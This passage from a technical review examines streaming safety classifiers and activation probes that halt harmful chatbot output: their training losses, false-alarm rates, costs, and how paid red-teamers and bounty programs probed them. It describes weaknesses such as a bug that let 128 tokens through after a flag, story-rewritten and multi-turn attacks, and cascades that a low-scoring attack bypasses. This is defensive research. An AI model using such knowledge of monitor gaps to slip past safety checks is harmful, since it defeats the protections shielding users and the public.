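Here $q_t$ is the new training target, and $c_t$ is the share of the total rise in the previous round's scores that had occurred by token $t$. The weight $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 over the rounds. Suppose a quarter of the rise came at "third" and the rest at "bench". With $\beta$ at 0.5, the target is 0.5 before "third", 0.625 at "third" and 1 from "bench" on. With $\beta$ at 0, those targets become 0, 0.25 and 1. The targets come from the probe's own scores, so they show where those scores rise, which may not be where the harm begins.

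This change in the labels mattered much more than the choice of layers. On prompts from S-Eval, another safety benchmark, adding layer selection to a simple probe left streaming F1 at 86.1. Adding the memory raised it to 87.5, and the refined targets then raised it to 93.6. The full system still scored 91.9 when it read just one chosen layer per token.

The gain came from fewer false alarms. A version that kept the label 1 for every token of a harmful response stopped 137 of the 467 harmless test responses, or 29%. The refined targets cut this to 38, or 8%, but raised the number of missed harmful responses from 10 to 31 out of 533. Giving every token the response's final label teaches a rough forecast of whether the response will turn out harmful, and a harmless response is stopped if it looks harmful at even one token.

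Wei and colleagues also made one of the fairest comparisons with text guards so far, because they first tuned the guards on the same training data. The table shows streaming F1 for ADTGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, the strongest of the tuned guards.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, tuned | ADTGuard |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval prompts, answers by Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| WildGuard prompts, answers by Qwen3-8B | 80.8 | 85.9 |
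| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| BeaverTails | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| WildGuard with its original answers | 78.3 | 73.9 |

The two have similar scores, apart from one clear win for each. In the first two rows, the text guard checked only every tenth token, which may have raised or lowered its score.

ADTGuard read the activations of Qwen3-8B Base, the version of Qwen3-8B from before it was turned into a chatbot, as it processed stored text, not those of the model that wrote the answers. In these tests it therefore worked as a text guard built on a separate large model. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B processing the same text. Those versions scored 93.1 and 93.5 on the S-Eval answers, almost the same as the Qwen version, and 83.6 and 82.5 on the new WildGuard answers, two to three points below it. ADTGuard seems to get most of its accuracy from a general understanding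 of the text, which any capable model can supply, and little from anything specific to the internal state of the model that wrote it.

*AERIC* starts from the opposite premise, that a model's activations hold information about the continuation that the text alone doesn't fully reveal. Its monitor reads the activations as the model writes and checks whether the response is drifting towards harm, compared with safe responses to the same kind of prompt. On dialogues with implicit harm, it ranked unsafe cases above safe ones more reliably than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream did. But that guard was trained to detect harm that is already visible, so a text guard trained to forecast harm might have caught the same signal.

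Kelp's scores also depended on details of the set-up. When Wei and colleagues trained it on Qwen3-8B Base, its streaming F1 on the WildGuard prompts was 60, compared with 83 in the original paper. The two groups used different versions of the model and different training settings, so a provider would have to measure a probe's performance on its own system.

### What it costs to check every token

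On Qwen3-8B, Kelp increased the time for a 1,024-token answer from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds (1.9%). ADTGuard, which does more computation per token, increased it from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds (12.4%). The two groups used different hardware, but each measured its own model with and without the probe.

These tests ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many at once. *PGuard* (2026), from the Alibaba team that also developed Kelp, measures the slowdown with eight simultaneous requests in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. PGuard combines several layers with weights that change at each token. Its variants either judge each token separately or add a memory. On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, SGLang produced 0.8% to 2.3% fewer tokens per second with PGuard than without it.

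Keeping the overhead that low took considerable engineering, because even a tiny probe can make the whole service wait for its result. PGuard updates its memory at every token but computes a risk score only at every tenth, so an alarm can come up to nine tokens late. The software also transfers the scores while the model continues generating.

*Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) uses a simpler method, a probe on one middle layer. The probe reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions and takes less than a millisecond per token. It is meant to replace the guard with a faster check, not a more accurate one. Stopping a bad response early also saves the cost of generating the rest, but that saving would be small in ordinary traffic. If a provider stops one reply in a hundred after a tenth of its length, it saves about 0.9% of its tokens, which would roughly cover the cost of running PGuard.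 Avoiding a separate guard saves much more. *PGuard* estimates that serving a second large model can raise the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the chatbot alone.

Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure doesn't show whether the alarms came before the unsafe content began, because that point wasn't marked in the responses.

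The false alarms are more informative. The table shows how often the systems stopped responses to harmless prompts. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots. The prompts in OR-Bench and XSTest sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Source of the prompts | PGuard, six versions | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.14–0.24% | 0.12% |
| WildChat | 4.4–5.4% | 1.9% |
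| XSTest | 1.4–2.4% | 0.8% |
| OR-Bench | 6.5–12.3% | 0.1% |

PGuard's rate is close to the text guard's on everyday instructions but more than twice as high on real conversations. The gap on OR-Bench is consistent with a probe that reacts to alarming questions, although the gap on XSTest is much smaller. A provider can send flagged responses to a slower, more careful guard. In a test with another Qwen model, this reduced the share of blocked responses on Alpaca from 0.215% to 0.056%.

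PGuard also needs separate training for every model it protects, because a probe built for one model doesn't work on another's activations. Training text is easier to reuse across models. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on responses written by Qwen3-14B, it did almost as well as with Qwen3-8B's own responses. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B it did notably worse, especially in streaming. Mixing responses from several models narrowed the gap.

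### When the inputs change

Google has tested how well probes work on inputs unlike their training data, for a system it later deployed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes check what users send, including whole conversations, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether they could flag an answer partway through. But long prompts create the same pooling problem as long answers, because the harmful part may be a tiny fraction of the text.

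Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In these long prompts, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of computer code. The first designs failed badly, and the changes made to fix them introduced new errors.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
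|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The average failed for the same reason as in the treasure-hunt reply, but this time hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the request. The attention probe can in principle give more weight to the request, but after training on short prompts it didn't give the request enough.

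MultiMax replaces the weighted average with the highest score in each of several learned components. This prevents harmless text from diluting the signal, but every additional token is another chance for a mistake. If one token in a million got a falsely high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. Google's chosen design averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, so that one stray score counts for less, and then uses the highest average.

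Training on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The new design avoids that cost. This is encouraging for long answers too, although a provider using it on a stream would have to accept a short delay while a window filled with harmful tokens.

The tests also covered changes other than length. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed 14% and 21% respectively. The larger model is more robust to these attacks, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe.

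Kramár and colleagues combine the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. It helps only where the probe is uncertain, so if an attacker finds a wording that the probe scores as clearly harmless, Gemini never checks the prompt.

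## Red-teaming and live traffic: deployed classifiers

The Gemini probes check what users send. Anthropic has built a similar system, combining a probe with a larger classifier, that monitors both what users send and the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic has tested this system with paid attackers and on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the earlier system, without a probe, that this one replaced.

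### The first generation

The 2025 system used an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that scored the response after every token without seeing the prompt. Both learned mainly from synthetic examples. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may do (explain high-school chemistry) and may not do (help purify restricted chemicals). A language model then usedi​t to generate both allowed and forbidden prompts and responses.

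For a response of $T$ tokens with the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the output classifier's training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\, p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate, after $t$ tokens, of the probability that the complete response is harmful. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is $-\log p_t$ for a harmful response and $-\log(1-p_t)$ for a harmless one. The first term also trains the classifier to predict the next token, which helps limit overfitting.

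The sum pushes the score of every prefix towards the label of the finished response. The output classifier therefore made noisy predictions of whether a response would end up harmful. Its best score for a prefix is the share of training responses beginning with that prefix that end up harmful.

This loss ignores the fact that a stop is final. If a guard scores "prize" at 0.6 and "under" at 0.2, it may already have ended the reply at "prize", and the lower score comes too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used a running maximum, in which each prefix gets the highest score so far:

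$$p_t = \max_{s \le t}\, \sigma(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the raw score at token $s$ and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. In a harmless reply, the 0.6 at "prize" now adds a loss of 0.92 at every later token, even if the scores there fall to 0.2, which would otherwise cost only 0.22 each.

The running maximum also lowers the best score for an ambiguous opening. Suppose an opening has $n$ tokens and a share $q$ of the replies that begin with it leak the secret. The classifier can raise its score as soon as a leak appears, but it can't lower the score again if the reply turns out harmless. A harmless reply thus carries the opening's score $p$ through its remaining $m$ tokens, and the loss is lowest at

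$$p = \frac{q\,n}{n + (1-q)\,m}$$

For the 22 shared words, with $q = 0.3$, this gives 0.26 if the five harmless words "lock and key until Sunday" follow, and 0.04 if 200 harmless words follow. The running maximum therefore loses some early warning to avoid false alarms, especially in long replies.

Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues started with the ordinary scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

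### What paid attackers found in 2025

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A language model compared each answer with a checklist of information that an unguarded model had provided.

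None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation, but doesn't identify which version it defeated.

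The version in the paper's bug bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use as a product. The better-known figures, a 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals and a 23.7% computing overhead, come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model. The rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, and the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. No single experiment therefore showed that the first generation could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and remain practical.

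A further comparison used a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts to separate the two classifiers' effects. Against a model with only its own safety training, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The input classifier could thus provide most of the protection before the model generated any output. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks and, used alone, might also have stopped many of those the input classifier blocked.

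### 128 tokens after the alarm

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the software around the classifier. Although the output classifier had flagged the harmful content, participants could still receive up to 128 tokens after the flag.

That is more than four times as long as the whole treasure-hunt reply. If the guard had fired at "bench", the bot could have finished its sentence and gone on giving directions for another 124 words. Forecasting would have helped little, since an alarm twelve tokens before the onset would still have let through up to 116 tokens from the onset on. A delay in the delivery software can easily cancel a lead of the size researchers have measured in models.

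Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in their paper on the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during their work too. They recommend testing the whole system end to end, since tests of the classifier alone can't reveal such bugs.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing of the first generation showed that attackers could sometimes disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it.

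To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be chance. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer.

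The exchange classifier also required 50% more computation, because a larger model processed every response. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a small classifier screened all exchanges and sent about 10% to a larger one. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, for example, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

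### How the probe treats a harmless opening

The probe is linear and reads all layers of the model that is writing. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over the latest 16 tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$. Like the 2025 classifier, the probe learns from a single label for each complete exchange, but the loss gives very different weights to different tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\left(y,\, \sigma(\bar z_t)\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

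With $\tau = 1$, the setting they used, a token with a score of 4 has almost 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4, so the loss depends mostly on the tokens the probe scores as most harmful.

In a hypothetical example, two replies share their first 22 words, which end in "The prize is under". One continues "the third bench in the rose garden", and the other continues "lock and key until Sunday". The probe scores each word either −4, which means a 2% probability of harm, or 4, which means 98%. The table leaves out the smoothing.

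| Reply and the probe's scores | Average loss with equal weights | Loss with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leak: −4 up to "third", 4 from "bench" on | 3.33 | 0.02 |
| Leak: −4 up to "rose", 4 at "garden" only | 3.88 | 0.06 |
| Leak: −4 throughout | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless: −4 throughout | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless: 4 at "prize" only | 0.17 | 3.98 |

With equal weights, the probe is penalized heavily for scoring the leak's opening as harmless, although that opening reveals nothing. Training would raise the opening's score until the penalties from the two replies balanced, at a probability of 50%. With the probe's own weights, the low scores add almost nothing to the penalty once "bench" has a high one, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both replies until evidence appears. A forecasting guard such as StreamGuard instead scores the opening by what tends to follow it.

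The last row shows what Cunningham and colleagues gain from this. The probe is penalized almost as much for a single false alarm in a harmless reply as for missing the leak entirely. This matches streaming, where one alarm is enough to end the reply.

But the loss penalizes late detection only slightly. Detecting the harm only at "garden" raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.06, although by then the reader of an undelayed stream would have the whole secret. The loss requires a high score somewhere in a harmful exchange, but when the score rises depends on the activations.

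Smoothing also catches long harmful passages better than short ones. In the leak, eleven of the last 16 words score −4 and five score 4, so their average is −1.5. A system that raised an alarm above 0 would never flag this reply. The detailed weapons instructions that Anthropic wants to stop run much longer than a password, so a 16-token window suits them better. In live use, the probe computes a moving average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

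Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Combining smoothing and weighting worked better than either technique alone, and better than the running maximum or the first generation's gradual shift to it. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

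### A late flag counts as a success

That 1.4% doesn't measure how much harmful text would have reached a reader. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model grade each complete response, and counted the attack as defeated if the probe or classifier raised a flag at any point. If a model wrote 1,000 words of instructions and the flag came at the 990th, the attack still counted as defeated. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may underestimate the success rate.

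The same rule applies to the comparisons between losses, between layers, and between probes and text classifiers, so a design could score higher by catching more attacks even if it caught each one later. This is a real possibility because the probe's loss barely rewards early detection. Cunningham and colleagues could have tested for it by grading only the text up to the flag.

The tests with live red-teamers are probably stricter, because participants submit answers they obtained. An answer that broke off after giving half the detail could presumably still count as a success for the attacker. This roughly matches the looser meaning of "in time", that the stream stops before the reader has enough to do harm. But an answer with 40% of the detail would count as a complete success for the defense. Neither paper reports how many harmful tokens appeared before the flags, so exposure in the strict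 sense remains unmeasured for both generations.

### Why the probe and the text classifier work better together

On the stored exchanges, the probe let fewer attacks through than the small text classifier from the cascade and almost matched the larger one, which Cunningham and colleagues built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers.

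The deployed version adds the two raw scores with nearly equal weights:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system stops a reply when its final score is above 0. The text classifier gives a harmful reply −1, which would miss it, but the probe gives it 2. The final score is 0.65, so the system stops the reply. The probe also gives 2 to a harmless question about chemistry, but the text classifier gives it a high-confidence score of −4. The final score is −0.7, so the answer continues.

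The classifiers can correct each other in this way only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by comparing how the classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed more closely than those of the probe and the larger text classifier.

The experiment supports a more modest reading of this result than Anthropic's summary, which says the probe appears to detect things the external classifier can't and compares the activations to gut intuitions. The exchange classifier reads the same prompt and response as the model, so the probe's advantage can't come from extra information about the text. The two text classifiers are both fine-tuned language models with similar training, which alone could lead them to make similar mistakes. The probe differs from both in its method and in the model it reads, Claude Sonnet 4.

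A probe on a different large model that only read the conversation might have helped just as much. ADTGuard, the multi-layer probe, performed almost as well on one test when its developers attached it to unrelated models. Cunningham and colleagues did not run this control, so their result shows that diverse classifiers help each other, but not whether the writing model's own state matters.

### A month of live traffic

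In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the Haiku-based classifier and uses their combined score. Otherwise it relies on the probe alone, so an attack that scores below the threshold never reaches the text classifier. Google's cascade for Gemini has the same weakness.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, which normally means that classifiers score real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, which would have ended in a refusal. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

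| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large text classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

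The clearest result is the drop in compute overhead. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports in its summary. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the first paper, but Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the first generation refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third, and the two systems with only exchange classifiers refused less traffic than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted all the traffic that the system flagged. Some of it may have been real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless traffic refused could be lower.

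Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

This is the lowest rate in the table, but one discovery is too few to establish a ranking. With one event in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the first generation's 0.019. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts by the same person aren't independent and because Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through the series. The bug bounty may also miss more capable attackers. For the cascade of two text classifiers, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated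 tools.

### Services that hold text and services that show it

The reader's exposure also depends on what a service does with text its classifier hasn't yet cleared. Providers handle this differently, and some let the developer choose. Microsoft's *Content streaming* covers OpenAI's models on Azure, and Google's *Safety settings* covers the Gemini API, which gives developers access to Google's models. The table combines these two documents with documentation from AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic.

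| Service and mode | What the reader may have seen when a check fails |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, default | only text that the service has scanned |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | everything sent before the scan found the problem |
| Azure OpenAI, default | only text that the filter has passed |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | everything up to the stop, which comes within about 1,000 characters of the violation |
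| OpenAI, delayed stream for suspicious users | nothing |
| OpenAI, stream with moderation scores | the whole response, if the developer displays it immediately |
| Claude API | any text streamed before the classifier intervened |
| Gemini API | no blocked content, but the rule for text already streamed isn't stated |

Microsoft recommends its default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. Customers had to apply for the asynchronous mode when Microsoft introduced it in 2023, but now any customer can turn it on.

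In a sample from Microsoft's guide, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends the words as the model produces them. The filter then reports protected material in a stretch of 991 characters and ends the stream, but the service has already sent the whole stretch. Microsoft's documented limit of 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, at a typical four characters per token. That is roughly twice as much as Anthropic's system let through because of an implementation error, which was a security flaw.

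Sending text before checking it also limits the remedies. AWS can mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, only in its default mode, which checks text before sending it. Microsoft warns that its copyright protection for customers may not cover text that the filter flags after it has been displayed. The delay from holding text looks small compared with these drawbacks, at about a quarter of a second in *SentGuard*'s calculations.

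### What the documentation covers for recent models

The code examples on OpenAI's page about delayed streams use a recent model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but its description of the classifier process still refers to GPT-5, so it's unclear whether the process has changed. Developers can separately request moderation scores with each response. If they stream the response, OpenAI sends the scores only after the model has finished, so developers who rely on them to protect readers have to hold the text until then. OpenAI describes the streaming mode of its Guardrails library as "fast but less safe".

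Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, reasoning that the models' own training covers most uses. Protections against the most serious harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. If a filter blocks a streamed response, the developer receives an error event. On Google Cloud, the filter also clears the response's content field, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, but this can't remove text that a developer's product has already displayed. A contributor to *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes the Gemini app as erasing the response so far and telling the user that it can't answer.

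Anthropic's streaming classifiers cover Claude 4 and all later models. A refusal can come before the first word or partway through the answer, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output. Discarding it keeps an unfinished answer out of later processing, but anyone reading the stream has already seen it. Anthropic also bills the developer for output streamed before the refusal.

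After a refusal, developers can send the request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that, in some cases, the second model can continue the first one's partial answer from where it stopped. Whether this is safe depends on how the second model tends to continue, since the same prefix can have a high future risk with one model and a low one with another.

Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, have the same kind of fallback. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent switches to an Opus model for cybersecurity requests, and says the checks also catch a large fraction of biology questions with both harmless and harmful uses. It therefore doesn't recommend the two models for professional biology research. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but expects the classifiers to keep blocking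 some harmless uses while it works on their accuracy. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Early data from Anthropic put Fable 5's fallback rate at under 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity and much of ordinary biology as well as weapons.

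A fallback is also milder than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. False alarms are therefore less harmful, and the best threshold is lower. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrong stop, the best threshold for stopping is 10%. If a wrong switch to another model is only a fifth as bad as a wrong stop, the threshold for switching is about 2%, which is low enough to catch some replies before any harm is visible.
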